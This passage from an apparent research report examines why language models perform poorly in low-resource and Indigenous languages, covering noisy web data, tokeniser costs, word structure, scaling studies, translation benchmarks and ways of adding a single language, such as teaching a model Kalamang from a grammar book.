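A newer audit, part of the Yiddish language model project *MameLoshnLM* (2026), examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a filtered version of Common Crawl in 101 languages that Google built to train its multilingual model mT5. Of roughly 143,000 documents, 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet, and at least another 29.8% appeared to be machine translations. The researchers identified the translations from web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site. This method misses machine translations on sites with ordinary addresses, so the true share is probably higher. More than half of the collection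 was therefore not written by a Yiddish writer.

Languages with a larger relative are at particular risk of being misidentified. Lucas and colleagues report that programs often mistake the Tupi-Guarani spoken in Brazil for Paraguayan Guarani, which has several hundred times as many speakers. A page in the smaller language may then end up in the larger one's collection, leaving less data for the smaller language and adding errors to the larger one's data.

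Machine-translated pages do more harm than Hebrew pages in a Yiddish collection, because they look right to anyone who does not know the language. Wikipedia is often one of the best sources of text in a small language, and the five languages that models named most reliably in the tests by Vasselli and colleagues were the five with their own Wikipedia edition. But anyone can add articles, including people who do not speak the language and rely on a translation program.

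In September 2025, the committee that oversees the languages of Wikimedia projects agreed to close the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, Greenland's official language, which has about 60,000 speakers. The committee's decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, explains that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Translation programs, most recently tools like Google Translate, had often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic training in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked plausible to outsiders but were unreadable or wrong.

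A model trained on such pages learns their mistakes as if they were Greenlandic. If a translation program then uses that model, people can publish more bad pages with it, and a later model may learn from those. This loop is plausible, but its size is unknown because the largest developers do not publish their training data. The closure stops new articles, but it cannot remove the old ones from copies developers have already downloaded.

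Machine-made text isn't always harmful. Meta's Omnilingual MT used *backtranslation*, in which a program translates real text from a small language into a larger one and the model then learns to translate in the opposite direction. Most of the mistakes are then in the text the model translates from, and the text it learns to produce comes from people.

Even correct text can cover too narrow a range of subjects and styles. Alastruey and colleagues note that large multilingual collections contain too much formal and religious writing and too little everyday language and dialect, and conclude that enlarging them does not reliably broaden their coverage. Khanna and Li (2025) write in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* that a model will struggle to discuss science in Zulu, for example, if its training text has no Zulu words for dinosaurs or evolution. For many languages, a second translation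 of the Bible would double the amount of text without adding the vocabulary of a clinic, a bank or a school timetable.

Collecting more text in the same way would therefore bring more of the same faults. Careful filtering would help, but in the Yiddish case it would remove over half of the documents, leaving even less text for a language that had little to begin with.

### Words broken into pieces

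*Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) uses the Yupik word *aghnaaguq*, from the Bering Strait region, as an example of a word that forms a whole sentence. It means "She is a woman" and has four meaningful parts. The English sentence has four common words, each normally one token. A tokeniser that had learned the four Yupik parts would also need four tokens. But most tokenisers build their list of tokens from text with almost no Yupik in it, so they have to split the word into letter groups that are common in other languages. In the worst case they use nine tokens, one for each letter.

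The average number of tokens per word depends heavily on the tokeniser. *VerChol* (2026), which proposes tokenisers based on grammar, reports about 1.2 tokens per word for English in every system it lists. Swahili averages about 1.8 with GPT-4o and 2.8 with Llama 3.1. Malayalam, a major language of southern India with its own script, averages 3.5 with GPT-4o and 16.3 with Llama 3.1. The average can be that high because a tokeniser can split a single letter of an unfamiliar script into several tokens.

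Counting tokens per word exaggerates the penalty for languages with long words, since each word expresses more. *Tokenization on Trial* (Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues, 2025) compared Greenlandic with Danish using the same legal texts in both languages. The Greenlandic test set had 16,665 words and the Danish one had 23,846. The Greenlandic words averaged 2.3 tokens each, or about 38,000 tokens in total. The Danish text needs at least one token per word, so the Greenlandic text takes at most 1.6 times as many tokens. However, the tokenisers in this test were trained on Greenlandic text, and a general-purpose one would probably do worse.

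#### What the extra tokens cost

Commercial models usually charge by the token. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that generating a million tokens of English with GPT-4o costs $5 to $20, and that generating the equivalent text in a language that needs twice as many tokens costs $10 to $40. Replies in that language also take twice as long, because the model writes one token at a time. According to the paper, doubling the tokens makes training four times as expensive. This overstates the cost of most training, where developers cut text into blocks of fixed length, so doubling the tokens doubles the number of blocks and roughly doubles the cost.

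Extra tokens also limit how much a model can read at once. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens can read about 103,000 words of English at 1.24 tokens per word, but about 46,000 words of Swahili at 2.8. A Swahili verb can include its subject, tense and object in one word, so the difference in content is smaller than the difference in words. Swahili speakers are still at a disadvantage when they want help with a long contract.

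A language's script affects its token count more than its word length does. *M-GATE* compared the number of tokens per character in each language with the number in English. Close European relatives of English needed only about 1.1 times as many. With Google's tokeniser, Tigrinya needed 3.4 times as many and Khmer 2.2 times. With the tokenisers of Mistral and NVIDIA, both needed 10 to 13 times as many. A company that processes Khmer text could therefore pay one provider about six times as much as another at the same price per token. Most Indigenous languages of Latin America use the Latin alphabet and avoid the highest token counts, but Inuktitut and Cherokee have their own scripts.

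Charging by the character instead of the token would not make prices equal across languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), a study of token costs in French and regional languages of France, cites earlier work by Petrov and colleagues showing that price differences remain because languages use different numbers of characters to express the same thing.

#### What the extra tokens do to learning

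In a comparison of 16 African languages, which *The Invisible Language Tax* also summarises, Lundin and colleagues found that accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. This doesn't show that splitting words causes the errors, because when a language has little training text, its words tend to be split into more tokens and the model also tends to learn it less well.

Ploeger and colleagues avoided this problem by training small translation models on the same 40,000 pairs of legal sentences and changing only how they split the Greenlandic text. They tried BPE, the usual method, which joins pieces that often appear next to each other, and Unigram, which starts with a long list of pieces and removes the less useful ones. They also tried Morfessor and FlatCat, two programs that look for meaningful word parts. They measured how well the pieces matched real word parts on 499 words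 and phrases from Greenlandic language courses. The match score averages the share of pieces that were real parts and the share of real parts that the method found. The translation scores are chrF and are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Match with real word parts | Danish into Greenlandic | Greenlandic into Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | – | 44.6 | 61.5 |
| BPE | 12% | 56.4 | 64.2 |
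| Unigram | 34% | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Morfessor | 31% | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| FlatCat | 29% | 63.2 | 57.0 |

Splitting words into smaller pieces in some way clearly helps a model write Greenlandic. Without splitting, 14.3% of the words in the test set had never appeared in training, while with BPE almost none were unknown. But splitting words into their meaningful parts did not reliably help. FlatCat was best for writing Greenlandic, while BPE was best for translating out of it, even though its pieces rarely matched meaningful parts. These results come from very small models and one kind of formal text. Ploeger and colleagues also cite a similar comparison by Mager and colleagues, in which splitting by meaningful parts beat BPE in Rarámuri, Shipibo-Konibo and Wixárika but not in Nahuatl.

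A large model can overcome a tokeniser that splits words in the wrong places if it has enough text. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025) scored how closely tokenisers follow real word parts, with 1 as a perfect match. Llama 3's tokeniser scored 0.08 for Sami, a language of the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and only 0.10 for Spanish, which Llama 3 handles well. In a language with little text, the model must also learn to handle the bad splits from too few examples.

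Once a developer has set a model's tokeniser, more training text cannot change it, although it can make up for a poor one. Developers can, however, reduce the number of tokens a text takes without more training text. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added new tokens to existing models for characters that had previously taken several. In tests on 12 low-resource languages, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 often processed the shortened input much as it had the original. Similar processing does not guarantee equally good answers, but the method is much cheaper than training a new model.

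### Word structure, tone and spelling

An English verb has four or five forms, such as *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking*. Kunwinjku, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, packs far more into its verbs. *Bootstrapping Techniques for Polysynthetic Morphological Analysis* (2020) estimates the number of possible Kunwinjku verbs by multiplying the options for each of 12 positions in the word. There are 157 options at the start, which can express subject, object and tense together, and 541 verb roots. Two other positions can hold nouns, with 78 options for general nouns and 32 for body parts. The remaining eight positions multiply the total by 23,040:

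157 × 541 × 78 × 32 × 23,040 ≈ 4.9 trillion

The total number of possible Kunwinjku verbs includes many that follow the rules but that nobody would ever say. Even so, if each verb took four tokens, a training set of 15 trillion tokens containing only Kunwinjku verbs could not include every possible verb once.

Like a person, a model can learn a language's word parts and how they combine without seeing every word form. But it has to see each part in enough different words to recognise it, and rare parts may never appear in a small collection of text. This is harder in languages such as Greenlandic, where many parts change their sound and spelling depending on what comes next. More text would help, but much less would be needed if it were chosen to include as many different parts as possible.

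Writing can also leave out information that speakers hear. In Yoruba, pitch distinguishes words: *ọkọ* is "husband", *ọkọ́* is "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* is "vehicle". People often leave out the accents that mark tone when they type, which makes all three look the same. Several Indigenous languages of southern Mexico, including Chatino, also depend on tone. A model can often work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence, as English readers do with *lead*, and more text improves its guesses. But a model can't learn where the accents go from text without them, so a program that reads Yoruba aloud or writes it for learners needs text that marks them.

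Competing spellings and dialects divide a language's text into smaller amounts. *M-GATE* left out Kurdish because it has two standard forms, two alphabets and no single authority to settle which sentences are correct. Its Quechua results cover only the Cusco-Collao variety, which by its estimate has under a million of the about 7 million Quechua speakers. Training sets often use the single label "Quechua" for all varieties. The 90 million tokens in the earlier example would then be a mixture, and a model could learn to write sentences that combine words and endings from several varieties. A reader in Cusco or Ayacucho might understand such a sentence but would not accept it as their own language.

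Khanna and Li trace this problem to missionary linguists, who described languages as separate objects with clear borders, and to the international language codes that still treat them that way. The codes make it possible to sort millions of pages, but they hide variation that speakers notice at once. Ploeger and colleagues found no published datasets for language technology in East Greenlandic or in the dialect of northern Greenland, although people write both on social media. Mexicanero is a variety of Nahuatl with about a thousand speakers. According to *Fortification of Neural Morphological Segmentation Models for Polysynthetic Minimal-Resource Languages* (2018), they commonly mix Spanish words with Nahuatl word-building. A filter that keeps only "pure" text could therefore discard ordinary Mexicanero.

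Adding more text helps only the varieties it comes from. Developers can also convert different spellings of a word into one, which gives the model more examples of each word. This requires someone who knows the language, and it means choosing a standard that some writers may reject.

### No training in how to answer

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on example answers. People also compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If nobody compares answers to questions in Quechua, nothing at this stage discourages a reply in Spanish. Pretraining may even encourage one, because web pages that contain some Quechua often continue in Spanish.

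*M-GATE* divides its 30 languages into three groups and says that all the major developers provide this later training and testing specifically for the ten in the top group. These ten include English, Chinese, Korean and Arabic, but no Indigenous language of the Americas. The amount of web text does not fully determine which languages are in the top group. Korean makes up 0.84% of Common Crawl and Arabic 0.65%, less than Czech (1.15%) or Indonesian (1.10%), which are in the second group. Developers chose to invest in Korean and Arabic, and could in principle make the same choice for Quechua.

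The best evidence that this matters in Indigenous languages is the IDB finding that 2024 models answered in a different language 35% of the time. The evidence is indirect, because a model might also switch languages if it fails to recognise the language of the question or cannot write it well enough to reply. Large models from about the same period could identify Quechua and Guarani almost every time, so failed recognition is an unlikely explanation for those two. Repeating the question with an explicit instruction to answer in Quechua is one way to separate the remaining explanations. If the model then writes good Quechua, it already knew the language but had not learned when to use it, whereas if it writes broken Quechua, it also needs more and better text.

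More web pages would do little to fix the first kind of failure, because web pages rarely contain a request followed by a helpful answer. Fixing it requires examples that speakers have written or checked, and people who can judge the model's replies.

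## Whether larger and newer models close the gap

An optimist could reply that nobody needs to repair these faults one language at a time, because models keep getting larger and better. The argument goes like this:

- Larger training runs include more text in every language, even the smallest.
- Much of what a model learns in large languages carries over to small ones.
- Better methods get more out of the same text.
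- The gap will therefore close without special effort for any particular language.

The conclusion could still hold if one claim were false, as long as the others were strong enough. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is weakest for the claim about text and strongest for the claim about methods.

### More text in every language

A training set ten times as large as the earlier 15-trillion-token example would hold about 900 million tokens of Quechua instead of 90 million, if Quechua's share stayed the same. But once developers have used all the Quechua text they have, they have to repeat it in larger training runs or let its share shrink.

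Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study by researchers at Google and three American universities, estimate what repetition is worth. Suppose a language has *U* different tokens and a model reads *D* tokens in it, counting repeats. Once *D* is larger than *U*, the text is worth this many fresh tokens:

*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ is 1, the second reading adds 63% as much as the first. Ten readings are worth just under twice as much as one, and the total never exceeds twice the value of one reading, however many are added.

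Hindi and Swahili showed this loss of value in the study's training runs. The text for those runs came from MADLAD-400, a cleaned version of Common Crawl in more than 400 languages. Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens in it as English. If developers can run short of Hindi text, they will reach that limit much sooner with Quechua.

### What carries over from large languages

Transfer between languages does occur, and ATLAS measures it on an unusually large scale. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments on models ranging from 10 million parameters to a few billion (the largest is 8 billion according to the abstract, but 2 billion according to the list of contributions). They tested how well the models predicted the next token in 48 languages.

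For models trained on several languages, a formula that predicted a model's score in one language from the amount of text in that language alone explained 70% of the variation in results set aside for testing. A formula that also counted text in the other languages, with a weight fitted to the data, explained 98%.

They then built a 38-by-38 matrix showing how much each language helps a model learn each of the others. The score for a pair compares a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language with a model trained on equal parts of that language and a helper language. If the second model needs 84 billion tokens in total to predict the first language equally well, the helper contributes nothing and scores 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the helper scores +0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the helper scores −0.5.

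English was among the five languages that helped most for 19 of the 30 languages in the main results, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. Pairs scored higher when they shared an alphabet or a language family, and the alphabet mattered more. The average score was still negative, at −0.23 for pairs with the same alphabet and −0.39 for the rest. Urdu and Pashto, which Longpre and colleagues class as low-resource, had clearly negative scores with every other language.

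The matrix is less solid than its size suggests, because the researchers measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs. It is also a poor guide to a language like Quechua, whose 90 million tokens would have to be repeated more than 450 times to reach 42 billion. Since 42 billion tokens of fresh Quechua aren't available, the practical choice is whether to start from a multilingual model or train a new one from scratch, and here the results are more encouraging. In eight languages, further training of a multilingual model beat training from scratch until the budget reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Someone with 90 million tokens of text would therefore do better to start from the multilingual model.

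### How much a model must grow

If developers add languages to a model without making it larger, it tends to get worse at each of them, because they all share the same parameters. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". ATLAS describes a model's penalty in one language, where lower is better, as:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in each language. *L*∞ is the penalty that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The positive value of φ (0.11) means that a model needs more parameters as languages are added, and the negative value of ψ (−0.04) means that it needs slightly less text in each language, thanks to transfer.

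Longpre and colleagues use this formula to calculate how much a developer must scale up to serve more languages without losing quality in the existing ones. Supporting four times as many languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language.

By the same formula, going from 100 languages to 7,000 would take a model about 2.8 times as large and 22 times as much text, or about a third as much text per language. This goes far beyond the experiments behind the formula, which used between 4 and 50 languages. If the estimate holds, it suggests that model size is the smaller obstacle. Developers can easily build a model three times as large, but most of the added languages have nowhere near a third of the text that the best-supported hundred have. The formula also leaves out the falling value of repeated text, so it understates the difficulty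 for the smallest languages.

ATLAS did not test the largest models. *M-GATE* counts a model as "frontier" above 500 billion parameters, more than 60 times the size of the largest model in ATLAS. The penalty for adding languages shrank as the ATLAS models grew, so very large models may lose little or nothing. Predicting the next token is also a narrower skill than answering a question or translating a letter, and only tests of the large models themselves can show how well they do those tasks.

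### What newer models can do

*M-GATE* provides such tests for 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Its publisher, RWS, sells language services, so it has some interest in showing that models still need linguists. RWS keeps the test sentences private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. Even so, the translation results are encouraging for several small languages.

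The test is a round-trip translation out of English and back. Three AI judges from different companies compare the original sentence with the one that comes back, and their average becomes a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the core meaning survived but something substantial was lost, and 0.75 means only minor detail was lost. The main results use the 50 hardest of 100 sentences. Three linguists also graded 300 of the round trips, and their average grades correlated at 0.78 with the judges' scores.

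Averaged over all the models, the score was 0.88 for German, 0.31 for Guarani and 0.30 for Quechua. Across 29 languages, the score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. Between German and Quechua, it fell by about 0.15 for every tenfold drop in share. The correlation was about as strong among Indo-European languages (0.86) as among the others (0.84), so it doesn't simply reflect the advantages of European languages.

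The gap has narrowed with successive releases. Over the period of the test, the average for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-resourced languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85, reducing the difference from 0.49 to 0.34. The best-resourced languages had little room to improve. The starting figures are uncertain because few of the models date from before 2025, and the trend compares different models rather than following one model over time.

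Individual models show the change more clearly. "Reasoning" in the table means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer.

| Model | Spanish | Quechua | Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
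| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

On this test, Spanish scores barely changed in two years, while the best Quechua score rose from near zero to a level at which most of the meaning is usually preserved. A buyer comparing these models in Spanish would see almost no difference between them, even though one scores four times as high as another in Quechua.

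Scores improved in Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, as well as in Quechua and Guarani. The best score was 0.68 in Fijian, up from GPT-4o's 0.36, and 0.78 in Dzongkha, up from 0.09. Fijian and Dzongkha each make up about 0.0001% of Common Crawl, the same share as Aymara.

These scores probably somewhat overstate how well the models translate, because a round trip can hide a bad translation in the middle, and neither the judges nor the linguists who checked them saw the text in the other language. But the scores also reflect errors in both directions, so a single translation into English is likely to be better than the round-trip score suggests.

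### Getting more out of the same text

GPT-5.5 scored 0.38 in Quechua without reasoning and 0.64 with it, although the model and its training text were the same. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini went from 0.12 to 0.47. In German, GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 both with and without reasoning. Adding reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons in *M-GATE*, by 0.05 on average across languages.

A likely reason is that these models have learned some Quechua words and endings but can't reliably retrieve them in a single pass. Writing several drafts and checking them against each other gives a model more chances to find the right form. Reasoning barely helps when a model has learned little of the language. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, rose only from 0.01 to 0.07 in Quechua.

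Skorobogat and colleagues found the same limit in a different round-trip test, where reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate in low-resource languages from 1% to 7%. They conclude that reasoning can prevent some serious errors but can't make up for words the model never learned. Reasoning often made translations of informal text worse.

Reasoning also costs more, because companies charge for the intermediate steps. On the grammar questions in *M-GATE*, GPT-5.5 produced about 84 times as many tokens with high reasoning as with none. A Quechua speaker whose app uses the cheaper setting gets the version that scored 0.38, regardless of the best published score.

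Specialised training also helped Meta's translation model, with 1 billion parameters, roughly match a general model with 70 billion, though the training data included newly collected translations. This supports the claim that better methods need less data, but not the conclusion that the gap will close without special effort.

Models have improved less at grammar than at translation, and the best average score on *M-GATE*'s deliberately hard sentences is only 0.36. The same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a sample not chosen for difficulty, so they can spot many ordinary mistakes. Scores in Quechua have also risen, with Gemini 3.5 Flash scoring highest at 0.43. This score is not comparable with those for other languages because each language has its own sentences.

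### Size or choice

Larger models usually do better in small languages than smaller models from the same company. But companies differ so much that a small model from one can beat a much larger model from another.

Skorobogat and colleagues' benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), is unusually hard, which makes the differences easy to see. A model translates each of 200 English passages through four other languages in turn and then back into English. An AI judge deducts 1, 5 or 25 points for each error, depending on its severity, and a score of at least 80 out of 100 is a pass. The South American chain is Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The African chain is Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the Central European chain is Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish.

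| Model | Central Europe | Africa | South America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning | 92% | 41% | 15% |
| GLM-5, reasoning | 94% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 86% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, reasoning | 83% | 4% | 1.5% |

Of the two Qwen3.5 models, the one with about eleven times as many parameters passed ten times as often on the South American passages, which supports the argument that larger models do better. But Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, passed 60% of the African passages, while Alibaba's older Qwen3, with 235 billion, passed almost none. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that Alibaba doesn't list Quechua or Amharic, among others, as supported in Qwen3.

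Gemini 3 Flash was the only closed model in the test and isn't Google's flagship, so the wide gap between it and the models below it reflects differences between companies as much as differences in size. Its 40% in South America is also better than it looks, because four of the five translations involve an Indigenous language, and an average success rate of about 80% on each of those four would be enough to produce that result. Because the result combines these translations, it is weak evidence of how well the model handles Quechua or Guarani separately.

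*M-GATE* reports a similar reversal. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time, scored 0.09 in both Quechua and Guarani. Gemma 4 31B scored more than twice as high in each. *M-GATE* notes that some companies leave low-resource languages out of their training data altogether, while others deliberately invest in them.

Maltese shows how much such investment can achieve. Maltese and Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda, each make up about 0.003% of Common Crawl. Kinyarwanda has 13 million speakers and Maltese about half a million, yet GPT-5.5 at high reasoning scored 0.88 in Maltese and 0.67 in Kinyarwanda. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, and the researchers suggest that carefully prepared translations and long institutional support explain its score. Its many Italian loanwords may also help. If official translations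 are the main reason, the best-performing language in the low-resource group succeeded through the kind of special effort that the optimist thinks unnecessary.

Mathematics tests measure the gap less directly. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) translated 500 mathematics problems into 18 languages, with native speakers checking every translation, and tested 27 models of very different sizes. The languages range from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 7,000 speakers, and include none from the Americas. Models still did worse in these languages than in the best-resourced ones, though larger models consistently did better and used shorter reasoning. Translating the problems back into a larger language, or asking the models to reason in English, did not help much.

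This evidence reflects mathematical ability more than language ability. The hardest of the four difficulty levels counts for 8/15 of the overall score, and Hämmerl and colleagues found that the results were related only weakly to how well a model translates and more closely to how well it follows instructions. Skorobogat and colleagues had already found that models ranked almost identically on a translated mathematics contest and on an English one. PluraMath therefore shows that size helps with hard problems in many languages, including some small ones, but not that it improves a model's command of those languages.

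### The languages that tests leave out

*M-GATE* includes only languages with a widely accepted standard form, an institution that sets the rules, one settled spelling system and little variation between dialects. Their written and spoken forms must also be reasonably close, and educated speakers must usually agree on whether a sentence is correct. These criteria make sense for a grammar test, because it would be unfair to mark a model down for a sentence that half of a language's speakers would accept. But they also exclude most Indigenous languages, including Otomí, which has no settled spelling system and varies too much between dialects.

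*M-GATE* acknowledges this bias towards languages with institutional support. All 30 languages are international, national or provincial, the top three levels on the scale it uses to describe a language's standing. The smallest, Dzongkha, has about 170,000 speakers and state support.

Other tests also restrict which languages they include. PluraMath required a native speaker with at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science for each language. ATLAS chose its test languages from those in FLORES. These rules have practical reasons, but they favour languages that universities, translators or government offices already work in.

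These results can therefore be read in two ways. One is that the gap is closing. Quechua, Guarani, Fijian and Dzongkha all have very little text online, yet the best models went from poor to fairly good in all four within about two years. If models can improve that much in Dzongkha, which makes up 0.0001% of Common Crawl, they may well improve in Aymara next, and then in other languages. Better reasoning may also help models with languages that no developer has thought about.

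On the other reading, the gap is moving to languages that are rarely tested. Two years ago it was between Spanish and Quechua, but it may now be between Quechua and languages such as Otomí, Bribri or Chatino, which have no government department writing in them and no large body of translations. Companies can work to raise their Quechua scores, but they usually have no Chatino score. The evidence for these smaller languages mostly comes from older or less capable models, including the 2024 and 2025 models that almost never identified Bribri, Chatino or Otomí without a list of options.

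The first reading is well supported for languages with a standard form and some official use, at least with the most expensive models. For other languages, the second is the safer assumption, because the features that qualify a language for a test, such as a standard spelling and a body of official text, also make it easier for a model to learn. Researchers could check which reading is right by adding several languages that fail *M-GATE*'s rules, such as Otomí, and having speakers of each variety judge the translations whenever a major new model appears. If these languages' scores rose at the same rate as Quechua's, the case for optimism would be much stronger.

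## What it takes to add one language

A community or ministry that doesn't want to wait for the next large model can work on its own language directly. The four main ways to do so need very different amounts of material and labour.

| Method | Material | Main work | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a word list and translated sentences in a model's prompt | A dictionary and one or two thousand sentences | A linguist's fieldwork, often finished years ago | Kalamang: rough translations |
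| Fine-tune a translation model | Thousands of translated sentences | Translation and some programming | Atayal: under 10% of sentences fully correct |
| Fine-tune a speech recogniser | Half an hour to ten hours of transcribed speech | Transcription and some programming | Amis: 30% of words wrong in textbook readings |
| Record new speech, then fine-tune | 50 to 500 hours | Hundreds of speakers, thousands of hours of transcription | Setswana: 13% of words wrong |

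### Learning from a grammar book

More than half of the world's languages have both a published grammar and a dictionary, according to an estimate cited in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. If a model could learn from these books as a student does, developers could add thousands of languages without new recordings or training.

The test case is Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia that the models had not been trained on. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues gave models a 500-page Kalamang grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They had the models translate 50 sentences in each direction and concluded that models can learn to translate this way. *Cartridges++* (2026), which reuses the test to study how models store long documents, uses a 138,435-token version of the prompt.

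A grammar book explains a language's rules and illustrates them with translated example sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* separated the explanations from the examples and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models from 2024. The scores are in chrF++, on 100 sentences.

| In the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
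| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations alone raised the scores by 12 to 15 points, perhaps because they quote many Kalamang words with their meanings. Adding them to the examples helped much less. The whole book did no better than the examples for translation into English. It scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but only 0.7 points higher when the examples included word-by-word glosses. The best prompt for translating into Kalamang did include the explanations, but it was nearly four times as long. In Nepali and Guarani, the example sentences beat the full book by up to four points.

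The researchers also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's roughly 1,200 examples. When translating into Kalamang, it came within 0.2 points of Gemini, which had been given the whole book. They advise anyone building a translation system to collect translated sentences rather than write more grammatical descriptions. Grammatical information was more useful for other tasks. For example, a list of Kalamang's grammatical features from a database helped Gemini tell real sentences from scrambled ones slightly better than the example sentences did.

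The Kalamang test has weaknesses too, since its sentences are few, short and easy. A follow-up by Hus and Anastasopoulos covered 16 languages. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this research, describes the follow-up's best results, chrF++ scores between 25 and 55 for translation into English, as almost usable. That seems generous for the lower end, since models that can barely read a language score about 20.

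Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (June 2026) also found that grammar passages helped little. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate using reference material in its prompt, then repeated the training with one kind of material left out. Leaving out the grammar passages lowered the chrF score by 1.5 points for translation into Kalamang and 0.2 points for translation into English. Leaving out the translated sentences lowered it by 7 and 9 points, and leaving out the dictionary lowered it by 8 and 7. However, each prompt held only two grammar passages, which a program had picked by matching spelling, so the model had little chance to learn from the rules.

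The main aim was to teach a model to use a dictionary and examples in any language. In training, the model wrote several translations of each sentence, and the training program scored them with chrF and adjusted the model towards the better ones. After practice on eleven languages and varieties, the model averaged 27 on five languages it had not practised, including Guarani, compared with 18 for the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice languages lowered the score to 9, apparently because the model had memorised those languages and relied less on the prompt. A community with a good dictionary could therefore benefit from a model that had never trained on its language. But 27 is a low score, and no speakers judged the translations.

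These experiments used a cheap 2024 model and models of three or four billion parameters. A 2026 model that reasons at length might benefit more from a book's explanations, but these results don't show whether it would.

### Why a little data helps speech more than translation

*FormosanBench* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested models on Amis, Atayal and Paiwan, three Indigenous languages of Taiwan with over 100,000 speakers combined. Its results are the clearest evidence of how much performance depends on the task.

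In translation to and from Mandarin, general models such as GPT-4o mini had BLEU scores of practically zero. The researchers tried putting ten worked examples in the prompt for one model, Mistral, and it still scored near zero. They then fine-tuned Meta's NLLB translator on 3,200 to 3,800 sentence pairs per language. On a 100-point scale, its BLEU rose to about 15 into Amis, 11 into Atayal and 6 into Paiwan, assuming the paper's scores run from 0 to 1. Native speakers estimated that under 40% of the Paiwan translations conveyed anything meaningful. The Amis translations contained words that looked right but had no real root.

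The BLEU scores for translation into Mandarin were about 0 for Amis, 0.5 for Atayal and 8 for Paiwan, but they may be misleading. BLEU counts words, and Mandarin has no spaces between them, so a program that doesn't split the text first gives almost every translation a zero. Contrary to the BLEU scores, the speakers found translation better from Amis into Mandarin than from Mandarin into Amis.

Ten examples appeared to help GPT-4o summarise Atayal Wikipedia articles, raising its score for word pairs shared with the real summary from 3 to 38 out of 100. But many of the articles describe villages in a fixed format, and the speakers found that GPT-4o had copied the format and filled in wrong facts, such as the number of ethnic groups.

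Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference in speech recognition. The table also includes *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa*, a study of an Arawakan language spoken in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela. Lin and colleagues report the number of recordings and words but not hours, so the hours for the Taiwanese languages are estimates that assume 100 to 150 words a minute.

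| Language | Hours of speech for training | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amis | 4 to 6 | 102.6% | 29.6% |
| Atayal | 4 to 5 | 105.7% | 31.5% |
| Paiwan | 2 to 3 | 109.8% | 37.3% |
| Baniwa | 0.5 | not measured | 37.5% |

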